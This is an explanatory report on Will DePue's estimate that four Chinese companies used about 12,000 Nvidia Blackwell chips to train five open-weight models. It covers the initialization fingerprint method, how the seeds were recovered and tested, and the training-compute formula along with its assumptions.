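# Will DePue's estimate of about 12,000 Blackwell accelerators behind five Chinese AI models

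## The estimate, the chips and the companies

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that four Chinese companies needed about 12,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to train five of their newest AI models. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, is American and needs a US licence to export Blackwells to China. The estimate covers only the final training runs that produced the released models, and it rests on the assumption that the companies used Blackwells for them. It excludes experiments, failed runs and the chips used to run the models for users, and it is not a count of chips that anyone has seen, bought or shipped.

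On 12 November, DePue reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that six Chinese models still carry traces of the chips that generated their starting values, and that the traces match Blackwell. US officials and journalists had already alleged that two of the companies behind these models were using Blackwell chips, but had not published technical evidence. As a side calculation, DePue then estimated how many chips each training run would have taken.

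The total became public through the press. Antipov (2026), *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, a Russian news article of 16 November, put it at about 12,000, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The report's text of 12 November gives lower figures for at least two of the runs. Its best estimate for the model Kimi K3, for instance, is 2,000 to 3,000 chips, while Antipov gives about 4,500. A figure from this estimate is therefore hard to interpret without the date of its source. Antipov notes that DePue rates the reliability of all these figures as low.

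### DePue and Unemployment Labs

DePue says that nearly three years at OpenAI included work on the video generators Sora and Sora 2 and on the post-training of o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. (Post-training turns a model that has learned from bulk text into a usable assistant.) An earlier hobby project ran a small GPT model in a web browser, on the computer's own graphics chip. DePue therefore knows first-hand how a large laboratory trains its models, but not necessarily what happened inside DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. The estimate uses no leaks from either company. It starts from the size of each model and the amount of text used to train it.

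DePue published the report under the name of a group called Unemployment Labs, with no co-author. TechCrunch describes the group as a nonprofit that DePue leads, according to Owen (2026) in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*. Tom's Hardware calls it "an independent research outfit" in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

### The four companies and their five models

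Of the four companies, DeepSeek is the best known outside China. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, which by 2019 ranked as the top Chinese hedge fund. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces part of DeepSeek's success to that origin, since firms that trade by algorithm often own and run data centres. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax is a start-up from Shanghai. Ant Group, a large financial-technology company that runs the payment service Alipay, also develops the Ling models.

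| Company | Model | Released | Blackwell type that fits the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

The sixth model with Blackwell traces, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro of November 2026, has no separate chip estimate. It was trained from the same starting values as Kimi K3, and Unemployment Labs thinks it may just be K3 with further post-training. If so, adding it to the list would have counted much of the same training run twice.

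### Weights, tokens and the units of training

A language model is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A formula that predicts a flat's rent as 12 times its floor area plus 200 has two weights, 12 and 200. A large language model has hundreds of billions. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the model predicts text well.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its finished weights for anyone to download. A researcher with enough storage can copy and examine all of Kimi K3's weights, for example, whereas a user of OpenAI's GPT-5 sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets text back. DePue could not have looked for chip traces in a model like GPT-5. Chinese developers turned to open release in late 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful training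 chips to China that October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later. Many Chinese laboratories first built on open models from the American company Meta.

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about a word or less. A model might split "unemployment" into "un", "employ" and "ment". Developers also measure training data in tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion of them. V3 is a useful example throughout this report because DeepSeek disclosed far more about that training run than any of the four companies has about the newer ones.

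V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them, called its active parameters, to process each token. Like many recent models, it contains many blocks, known as experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The memory the model takes up depends on all 671 billion weights, while the arithmetic for each token depends mainly on the 37 billion active ones. A very large model of this kind can therefore take fairly little computation to train, and anyone who estimates the number of chips from its total size will get a figure that is far too high.

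That arithmetic is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, so multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 is one FLOP, and adding the result to 3.1 is another. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second.

A GPU-hour is one GPU (the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) working for one hour, so ten GPUs running for a day make 240 GPU-hours. In testimony to the US Congress, Gregory Allen cites DeepSeek's own figure of 2,788,000 GPU-hours for V3. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Allen uses, that comes to about $5.6 million. Estimating the number of chips from GPU-hours also requires assuming how long the run lasted, because a thousand chips running for two months use as many GPU-hours as two thousand running for one.

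### From Hopper to Blackwell

An accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. A computer's main processor has a modest number of powerful cores, each able to work through long and varied instructions. An accelerator is less versatile, but has thousands of small arithmetic units that do the same operation on different numbers. Nvidia's GPUs started out as chips for 3D graphics in video games, according to China Money Network. In graphics, the colour of each pixel can be calculated almost independently of the next. Multiplying a model's inputs by its weights similarly involves many calculations that can be done at the same time.

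Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H200 and the H800. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, sold in China until the US government blocked those sales in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Blackwell is the next generation. The GB200 and GB300 are packages that each join two Blackwell GPUs to one general-purpose Nvidia processor. DePue counts GPUs, so each package counts as two.

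According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 peaks at about one quadrillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, and the B200 at about 2.25 quadrillion. Most of the gain comes from the streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which Nvidia groups a GPU's arithmetic units. Each block in the B200 does about twice as much work per second, while the number of blocks rises only from 132 in the main data-centre version of the H100 to 148. Both generations run roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and Blackwell also supports 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper does not.

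The difference in memory is about as large. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and an H200 holds 141, while Blackwell chips hold about 180 to 288, depending on the type. A B200 moves data in and out of its memory at about 8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. This speed matters because arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, and many training runs reach well under half of a chip's peak speed.

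Hopper chips can train the same models, but a company needs more of them. Based on peak speed alone, a job that runs on 1,000 B200s would need about 2,250 H100s to finish in the same time, and the H100s would use more electricity and cabling.

Developers use thousands of chips at once mainly to save time. V3's training took 2,788,000 GPU-hours, which would be about 318 years on a single H800. DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048 H800s, which shortens the run to about 57 days. A single chip also has too little memory. At two bytes per weight, V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes, enough to fill seventeen H100s, and training usually needs several times as much again for the running records kept for each weight.

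The chips also have to stay synchronised. Each group processes a different batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then pool their results, update the weights and start on the next batch. Because this exchange happens thousands of times in a run, one slow connection can delay the whole cluster, so developers normally keep the chips close together and connect them with very fast links. A company that trains a model this way needs its 2,000 or 3,000 chips at the same time and usually in the same data centre. It does not have to own them, because Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

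### The export rule

Exporting a Blackwell chip to China requires a licence from the US Commerce Department, and Unemployment Labs notes that nobody has reported one. A Trump administration official told Reuters that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China," a remark the Alliance for American Manufacturing repeated. Chinese buyers have been allowed to purchase the slower H200 under certain conditions since 2026.

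The administration announced that change on 8 December 2025. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, it made the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department loosened its policy for reviewing licence applications. The US government also takes 25%, which China Money Network describes as a share of sales and Owen, following TechCrunch, describes as a tariff. The two descriptions probably refer to the same arrangement. Sizov (2026) explains in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* that the shipments must take an indirect route, which allows the United States to claim the tariff.

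Early in 2026, the conditions attached to the approvals were still delaying shipments, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. In November, China Money Network still described approvals as complicated and Beijing as reluctant to let H200s in while China's own chip industry was making progress. An H200 would in any case leave a Hopper trace, so legal purchases of that chip cannot account for what DePue found in the five models.

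US rules have tightened since DePue's report. In *Jensen Huang is back*, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported on 25 November that new US measures would curb Chinese access to advanced chips and to data centres overseas. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) discuss an interim final rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and expect further legislation. The companies had released all five models by the end of October, so they finished training them before the new measures arrived.

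## What the model weights show about the hardware

The published weights provide strong evidence about the type of chip that generated each model's starting values, but weaker evidence about the chips that then trained the model. DePue's estimate assumes that Blackwells did both, because it converts each model's entire training into a number of Blackwell chips.

### How a chip's layout ends up in the weights

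Before training, a developer has to give every weight a starting value, a step called initialization. Developers use small random-looking numbers, because if the values were identical, training would keep changing many of the weights in exactly the same way. The numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that turns one chosen number, the seed, into a long series without any visible pattern. The same seed always produces the same series, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly. Many laboratories build their models in PyTorch, a software package whose generator for GPUs is called Philox.

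A GPU splits the work among threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. Each thread produces its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed and on the thread's position in the line. The threads write their first numbers side by side, then their second numbers in the next stretch, and so on. Suppose that a chip has to fill 12 weights, and let A1 stand for thread A's first number and A2 for its second. The same seed then gives these results with three threads and with four:

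| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

Only the first three weights are the same in both rows. Thread A's second number comes fourth with three threads and fifth with four. Anyone who knows the seed can therefore work out the number of threads from the order of the values. In a similar example that Owen takes from DePue's report, with 48 and 40 threads, only 6% of the values stay in place.

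On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs). In a large enough initialization, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each SM, which gives the following counts:

| Chips | SMs | Threads | Position of the first thread's second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (main data-centre version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | 270,337 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 303,105 |
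| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 311,297 |

A small initialization leaves no such trace, because it needs fewer threads than any of these chips has. Large language models contain many blocks of weights big enough to leave one, such as DeepSeek-V3's token embedding table, which has more than 900 million weights.

DePue's method cannot distinguish between chips with the same number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), such as the H800 and H200 or the B200 and B300, because they leave the same trace in a model's weights. Unemployment Labs lists H800s for DeepSeek-V3 and the older Kimi models only because the companies disclosed using them.

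### Recovering the seed

Training changes most of a model's weights many times but leaves a few almost unchanged. A model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. Developers often reserve some tokens that never occur in the training text, so the rows for those tokens can keep almost exactly their starting values. Most other weights keep only a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, according to DePue's report as Owen quotes it.

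Even a weak correlation can be detected when there are many weights to compare. For a million pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.001. A correlation of 0.05 would be too weak to see on a graph, but it is 50 times that typical variation, or 50 sigma.

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that the starting values leave lasting marks. It shows that untrained language models already have small, reproducible biases in their predictions, which depend on the seed, and uses these biases to recognise which starting point a trained model came from. The method identifies related models but not chips, so it supports only the first part of DePue's argument.

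DePue did not know the seeds, so he generated the starting values for each candidate seed and thread count and compared them with the published weights. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations. With so many attempts, some will fit quite well by luck. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best lucky match would be about 8 sigma, and the usual formula for random variation gives a slightly lower figure, just over 7. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the report reached 20.

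DePue then tested each recovered combination, unchanged, on weights not used in the search. A combination that fitted the first set by chance would almost certainly have failed on the second.

The search can still miss a model. PyTorch accepts about 18 quintillion different seeds, so 6 trillion combinations cover a tiny fraction of them, and the search would probably miss a model whose developer picked a long random seed. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0 from the Chinese company Meituan, which says it trained the model entirely on specialised AI chips of another kind. The missing fingerprint is consistent with Meituan's account but does not confirm it, because the search could have missed one.

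### Tests with known answers

Figures like 49 sigma rule out luck, but not a systematic flaw in the method. DePue therefore tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it matched the disclosure every time. A method that was wrong about 12% of models would get all 24 right only about one time in twenty.

Training hardware is known for fairly few models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* audited the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main platform for open models, as of May 2026, and found that developers disclose their training hardware only sparsely.

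The newest models that DePue could read from other Chinese companies (Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun) all match Hopper, so the method does not simply misclassify every recent Chinese model as a Blackwell model.

The most direct evidence comes from tests on real chips. DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and compared the output with 469 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights. Antipov reports that 461 rows matched with a correlation above 0.99, and that 445 of those were bit-for-bit identical. An H100 could not reproduce them. DePue also used the seed recovered from Kimi K3 to reproduce all 13 of that model's surviving rows on a GB200. For the other four models, DePue compared the weights only with calculated layouts.

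DePue has published the test code and samples of the weights, so other researchers can repeat some of the experiments. The tests on physical chips should be fairly cheap to repeat, since they need only one chip of each type. Antipov wrote that, as of 16 November, no one had independently confirmed all the findings.

### The AMD alternative

A layout with 148 or 152 SMs does not strictly prove that Nvidia made the chip. Its American competitor AMD sells the MI300X accelerator, which a user can restrict to 148 or 152 of its processing units. DePue confirmed that an MI300X restricted this way puts the numbers in the same places as a Blackwell.

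To tell Nvidia's chips from AMD's, DePue looked at a calculation for which they give very slightly different results. The published weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rule out AMD for that model. The two companies' chips disagreed on 377 values, and according to Owen, the weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which leaves 14 that matched neither.

The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them too, because several companies would separately have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way and all arrive at numbers that happen to match Blackwell. This is a good argument, though it relies on how companies normally behave rather than on measurements of the weights.

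If one of the companies did use AMD chips, the export question would change little, since the MI300X is also restricted from export to China, but the estimate would change more. AMD lists the MI300X's peak speed on 16-bit numbers at about 1.3 quadrillion FLOP per second, compared with 2.25 quadrillion for the B200. Based on peak speed alone, the company would have needed about 1.7 times as many chips, none of them Blackwells.

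### From starting values to training

A single accelerator can generate billions of initial weights in seconds, while training takes hundreds or thousands of chips several weeks. A company could rent one Blackwell server, initialize a model on it, copy the weights to a cluster of Hoppers and do all the training there. The finished model's weights would still show that it was initialized on a Blackwell.

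Companies have little reason to initialize a model on one generation of chips and train it on another. The program that trains a model usually initializes it first, on the same machines. The 24 models with disclosed hardware offer some evidence that this is normal practice. Developers generally disclose the chips they used for training, whereas DePue's method detects the chip used for initialization. If developers often switched generations between the two steps, the disclosed and detected chips should have differed for some of the 24 models. But these developers were open about their hardware, and many of them may have had only one generation of chips to use, so their practice may not be representative of a Chinese company with a few Blackwells and a large stock of Hoppers.

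At each of the four companies, the older models match Hopper and the newest match Blackwell, which also fits a real change of training hardware. For instance, Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash matched Hopper in August 2026, and Ling-3.1-flash matched Blackwell in October. DeepSeek's two V4 models have different Blackwell layouts, so the company had access to at least two types of Blackwell machine, more than it would have needed just to initialize its models.

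Some companies may have divided the training between different chips, which is more likely than a complete switch. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra has a 152-SM fingerprint, and its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. The fingerprint is correct, but it does not show how much of the training ran on GB200s.

Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300. A researcher who looked only at that part would wrongly conclude that the whole model began on Blackwells. Moonshot posted K2.7-Code six weeks before K3, so it may still have been using both Hoppers and Blackwells while it trained K3.

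If a company did part of the training on other chips over the same period, the number of Blackwells would fall roughly in proportion. For example, if Moonshot did 40% of K3's arithmetic on Hoppers, the best estimate in the 12 November text would drop from 2,000–3,000 Blackwells to 1,200–1,800.

There is also evidence from outside the weights for DeepSeek and Moonshot. In December 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwells, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) adds that the reported number of chips was in the thousands, far more than initialization requires. The Information relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched".

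A senior US official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of US chips before the release. If the official meant V4, DeepSeek either did not try to remove them or missed the ones DePue found.

The evidence about Moonshot is less specific. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that the company had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. This makes it more plausible that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwells, but access alone does not show which model it trained on them. None of these allegations concerns MiniMax or Ant Group, so the inference that MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash were trained on the same type of hardware that initialized them depends almost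 entirely on what developers normally do.

DePue's own statements differ in strength. The report says that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the conclusion that the models were trained on Blackwells. But in an X post quoted in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), DePue announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwells. The Tom's Hardware headline likewise describes the models as "trained using" the chips, while PC Format calls the evidence circumstantial. The report's wording is the most accurate. The evidence that the models were initialized on Blackwells is very strong, especially for V4-Flash, and training on them is the most likely explanation. But nobody has shown that any of the five models was trained entirely on Blackwells.

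### Why six models count as five training runs

DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro count as two runs. Their fingerprints have different thread counts, so the models cannot have started from the same initial values.

Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, by contrast, share both a seed and a layout, which fits Unemployment Labs' suggestion that K3.1-Pro is a continuation of K3. But Moonshot may also have trained a new model from scratch and left the seed unchanged, which is easy to do. The release dates do not rule this out, because Moonshot released K3 in July and K3.1-Pro in November, leaving enough time for a second run of two to three months.

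Comparing the trained weights of K3 and K3.1-Pro would probably show whether Moonshot continued training K3 or started again from the beginning. If it continued from K3, most of K3.1-Pro's weights should still be very close to K3's. Two separate training runs normally produce very different weights even from the same starting values, unless the developer also repeats the data and settings exactly. If Moonshot trained K3.1-Pro from the beginning, the estimate omits a run that may have been as large as K3's.

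## How training compute is turned into a number of chips

To estimate how many chips a model needed, DePue divided the total arithmetic of its training run by the arithmetic that one chip could do in the time available:

chips = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds of training)

The top half of the fraction is the training compute in FLOP. In the bottom half, multiplying a chip's peak speed by utilization, the share of that speed the run achieves, gives the chip's actual speed. A builder can work out the size of a crew in the same way. If a wall needs 12,000 bricks and each bricklayer lays 500 a day, finishing it in six days takes four bricklayers.

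The number of active parameters can be calculated from a model's published weights and settings, and Nvidia publishes the peak speeds of its chips. Developers often disclose the number of training tokens, but rarely how long a run lasted or what share of the chips' peak speed it reached. DePue therefore had to assume the duration and the utilization. Unemployment Labs gives 35% utilization for every model and a duration of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

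### Where the 6 comes from

Training takes about six FLOP per active weight for every token. The earlier rent formula, 12 times the floor area plus 200, helps show why. To predict the rent of a 50-square-metre flat, the program multiplies 12 by 50 and adds the result to 200, which makes 800. Using the weight of 12 in a prediction therefore takes two FLOP, one for the multiplication and one for the addition.

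If the true rent is 900, the prediction is 100 too low, and the program calculates how to change the weight. It multiplies the error of 100 by the floor area of 50, because changing the weight affects the prediction more for a larger flat, and adds the result to a running sum for all the flats in the batch. The multiplication and addition take another two FLOP.

The last two operations are needed because each layer of a language model takes the previous layer's output as its input. To correct the previous layer, the program must work out how the error depends on that layer's output. It multiplies the error by the weight and adds the result to the contributions of the other weights. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes these three steps as three matrix multiplications, each handling thousands of weights and tokens at once.

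For V3, with its 37 billion active weights, that makes about 222 billion FLOP per token.

### What the formula leaves out

The factor of 6 covers only arithmetic that involves weights. Models also use attention, which compares each token with the tokens before it and so takes more computation per token in long texts than in short ones.

V3 learned mostly from passages of up to about 4,000 tokens, so attention took fairly little compute. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports each chip's speed as 385 trillion FLOP per second counting only comparisons with earlier tokens, and 432 trillion counting comparisons in both directions. The difference of 47 trillion comes from comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't need. Comparisons with earlier tokens take about the same amount of arithmetic, so attention is roughly 12% of the arithmetic V3 needs.

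After the main training, DeepSeek trained V3 to handle longer texts, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. Based on the batch sizes in the technical report, this stage used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% as many as the main stage. But it took 119,000 GPU-hours, 4.5% as many as the main stage, so each token needed about five times as much chip time. Attention probably explains much of the difference. DePue's formula could therefore underestimate the chips needed for a model trained largely on long texts, unless its developer used a form of attention that needs less compute.

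The formula also omits recomputation. A training program can save memory by discarding some intermediate results and calculating them again when it needs them. DeepSeek did this in V3 for a few steps that take little compute, and reported only a small overhead. If a company recalculated everything, it would do the arithmetic for each prediction twice, and the 6 in the formula would become an 8.

The formula counts only the tokens used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. V3's post-training added only 5,000 GPU-hours, about 0.2% of the total, but developers now use far more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the successful answers. For a model trained with a lot of it, the formula could miss a substantial part of the final run.

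### Peak speed and number formats

The relevant 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit number formats are BF16, FP8 and FP4. Chips run faster on the shorter formats because they need smaller circuits, but a 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values.

Nvidia's data sheets are easy to misread because they often give the speed of a whole server or rack, and often the speed with sparsity. With sparsity, a chip running a model in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero skips the zeros and can run up to twice as fast. Ordinary training does not produce this pattern, so the estimate needs the speed without sparsity, called the dense speed.

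For the DGX B200, a server with eight B200s, Nvidia (2026) lists FP8 speeds of 72 petaFLOPS (quadrillion FLOP per second) with sparsity and 36 without. The speed without sparsity, called the dense speed, is therefore 4.5 petaFLOPS per chip. For a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, Nvidia lists 360 petaFLOPS in BF16 with sparsity, which is 5 per GPU. The dense speed is half that, 2.5 per GPU. Using 5 instead of 2.5 in DePue's formula would give half the correct number of chips.

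The table gives dense speeds per GPU, in quadrillion FLOP per second. The figures come from these data sheets, Nvidia's page on the GB300, and a comparison table from the hardware seller Exxact.

| GPU | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | not supported |
| B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 14 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |

DePue's fingerprints cannot distinguish a GB200 from a GB300, or a B200 from a B300, but this hardly affects the chip estimate. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the GB300 has the same BF16 and FP8 speeds as the GB200, and its improvements are in FP4 and memory. Only a company that trained in FP4 would have needed noticeably fewer of the newer chips. The fingerprints do distinguish the B200 and B300 from the GB200 and GB300, and BF16 speeds differ by about 11% between the two pairs.

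The choice of format has a much larger effect. The think tank IFP estimated how far the United States would lead China in computing power from AI chips made in 2026 if China received no American chips. The estimated lead was 21 times using Blackwell's FP8 speed and 49 times using its FP4 speed, with no other change.

### The 35% utilization

At 35% utilization, a B200 does about 0.8 quadrillion FLOP per second in BF16, instead of its peak of 2.25 quadrillion. Much of the loss comes from chips waiting. DeepSeek split V3's layers among 16 groups of chips, and each group passed its results to the next. Some groups were idle at the beginning and end of each training step. The engineers measured this idle time at about 2 seconds of each 20-second step.

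Communication also slows training. V3's experts were spread across many chips, which constantly had to send tokens to one another. DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of each H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors for this traffic, leaving fewer for the model's arithmetic.

DeepSeek's engineers report a utilization of 38.9% for V3, which counts the computation used for attention. DePue's formula leaves attention out, so it needs a lower utilization to give the right number of chips. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At 222 billion FLOP per token, excluding attention, each of the 2,048 chips performed 342 trillion FLOP per second, or 34.6% of the H800's BF16 peak. DePue's 35% is therefore almost exactly right for V3, and it should also account for the missing attention at least in other models trained on passages of similar length.

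Both percentages compare V3's speed with the BF16 peak, although DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8. By DePue's formula, V3 reached only about 17% of the FP8 peak. FP8 should in theory have doubled the speed of those multiplications, but it didn't reduce the waiting, and DeepSeek kept some calculations, including attention, in more precise formats. The 35% already includes whatever speed V3 gained from FP8. A company that trained entirely in BF16 might well have reached less than 35% and needed more chips than DePue's formula gives.

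These measurements all come from Hopper chips, and utilization on Blackwell could be higher or lower. Communication should be less of a problem on Blackwell. Each GPU in a DGX B200 has links of 1,800 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its server, 4.5 times the H800's deliberately limited 400, while its arithmetic is only about 2.3 times as fast. Blackwell also supports number formats that scale small groups of values separately. DeepSeek had to do this with extra steps on the H800 to make FP8 precise enough.

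On the other hand, new chips need new software, which may take engineers months to tune. DeepSeek wrote its own training framework for V3 and was unusually good at getting speed out of restricted chips. MiniMax and Ant Group probably didn't have all the same advantages when training their first known Blackwell models. A utilization of 25% or 50% seems possible for any of the five runs.

### The length of the run

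Training duration is the least well-supported input, because the weights contain no record of how long training took and a company with few chips could have trained for longer. Two to three months is still a sensible guess, since a developer that takes much longer risks releasing a model that competitors have already overtaken.

Unemployment Labs' best estimate for Kimi K3 on 12 November was 2,000 to 3,000 chips, and its best estimate for Ling-3.1-flash was 1,100 to 1,650. In both cases the upper figure is exactly 1.5 times the lower, so the ranges probably come only from varying the assumed duration between two and three months.

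The K3 estimate ranges from 2,000 chips running for 90 days to 3,000 running for 60, and both come to about 4.3 million GPU-hours. Moonshot could have done the same training in six months with 1,000 Blackwells. The GPU-hour figure is more reliable than the chip count because it doesn't depend on a guess about how long the run took. But most readers of the estimate want to know how many restricted chips a company could use at once, and GPU-hours are a less useful measure of that.

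### The check against DeepSeek-V3

To test the formula, DePue applied it to DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek disclosed the number of chips. The result was 2,000 to 2,500, compared with the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used. The calculation is short enough to repeat here:

1. The training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. An H800 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, and 35% of that is 346 trillion.
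3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 9.5 billion seconds of work for one chip, or about 2.64 million GPU-hours.
4. Spread over 2,048 chips, this takes about 54 days.

DeepSeek disclosed 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pre-training, so the formula's result is only about 1% too low. The total of 2,788,000 also includes training on longer texts and post-training. Getting DePue's figure of 2,000 to 2,500 chips requires spreading the pre-training GPU-hours over 44 to 55 days.

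The check also fits BF16 speeds much better than FP8 speeds. At the H800's FP8 speed and the same 35% utilization, V3 would have needed only 1.3 million GPU-hours, about half of what DeepSeek disclosed. The formula would then give 2,000 to 2,500 chips only if the run lasted 22 to 27 days. Unemployment Labs says the check uses "the same arithmetic" as the estimates for the new models, so DePue presumably used BF16 speeds for Blackwell too.

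The 1% error is limited evidence for the formula because DePue may have derived the 35% utilization figure from V3 itself. Solving the formula for utilization with V3's disclosed GPU-hours gives 34.6%. If DePue chose 35% this way, the check had to succeed. It would still help calibrate the formula to a real run by one of the four companies, but it would not be an independent test.

DeepSeek's figure may not be a complete record of the chip time either. The technical report gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000. DeepSeek probably multiplied its normal training speed by the amount of data instead of adding up the hours from a log. If so, the figure leaves out any time the cluster stood idle after a fault. DeepSeek says that V3's training was remarkably stable and that it never had to go back to an earlier version of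 the weights, so the missing time may be small. A company with more interruptions would need more chips, or more days, than the formula gives.

The check doesn't support the assumption of two to three months. With a run of 60 to 90 days, the formula gives only about 1,200 to 1,800 chips for V3, which is 11% to 40% fewer than DeepSeek used. If the other companies also prefer to finish in less than two months, they needed more chips than DePue's best estimates. But V3 is only one run, and DeepSeek may have finished quickly because V3 took fairly little compute to train.

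### How much each assumption matters

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any input changes the chip count in proportion. Doubling the tokens doubles the number of chips required, while doubling the utilization halves it. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. The baseline is a 75-day run on B200s, assuming 35% utilization and BF16 peak throughput, and each other row changes one assumption.

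| Assumption changed | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,410 |
| Utilization of 25% | 1,980 |
| Utilization of 50% | 990 |
| Duration of 45 days | 2,350 |
| Duration of 120 days | 880 |
| FP8 peak instead of BF16 | 710 |

Switching to FP8 lowers the chip count the most, but that row is also the least realistic. It assumes that the company reaches 35% of the FP8 peak, or 70% of the BF16 peak, which is twice what DeepSeek achieved with V3. At V3's 17% of the FP8 peak, the invented model needs about 1,430 chips, almost the same as in the starting case. A company that used FP8 on Blackwell much more efficiently than DeepSeek did with V3 would need fewer chips than that, but more than the row shows.

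Training duration affects the chip estimate more than utilization does here, mainly because so little is known about the duration. Errors in the two assumptions can also push the estimate in the same direction. For the same model size and amount of training data, the company would have needed about 3,290 chips at 25% utilization over 45 days, but about 620 at 50% over 120 days, a more than fivefold difference.

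DePue's full ranges of 12 November are wider still. The top is eight times the bottom for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 18 times for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reasonable uncertainty about utilization and duration can explain a good part of this spread. The rest presumably comes from uncertainty about the number format and the details of each model, especially how many tokens its developer used.

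## What is known about each of the five training runs

DeepSeek has published the number of tokens it used to train each V4 model, so DePue only had to guess how long those two runs lasted and how efficiently the chips worked. Moonshot has not published a token count for Kimi K3, so the chip estimate for that model depends heavily on a guess about how much training data it used.

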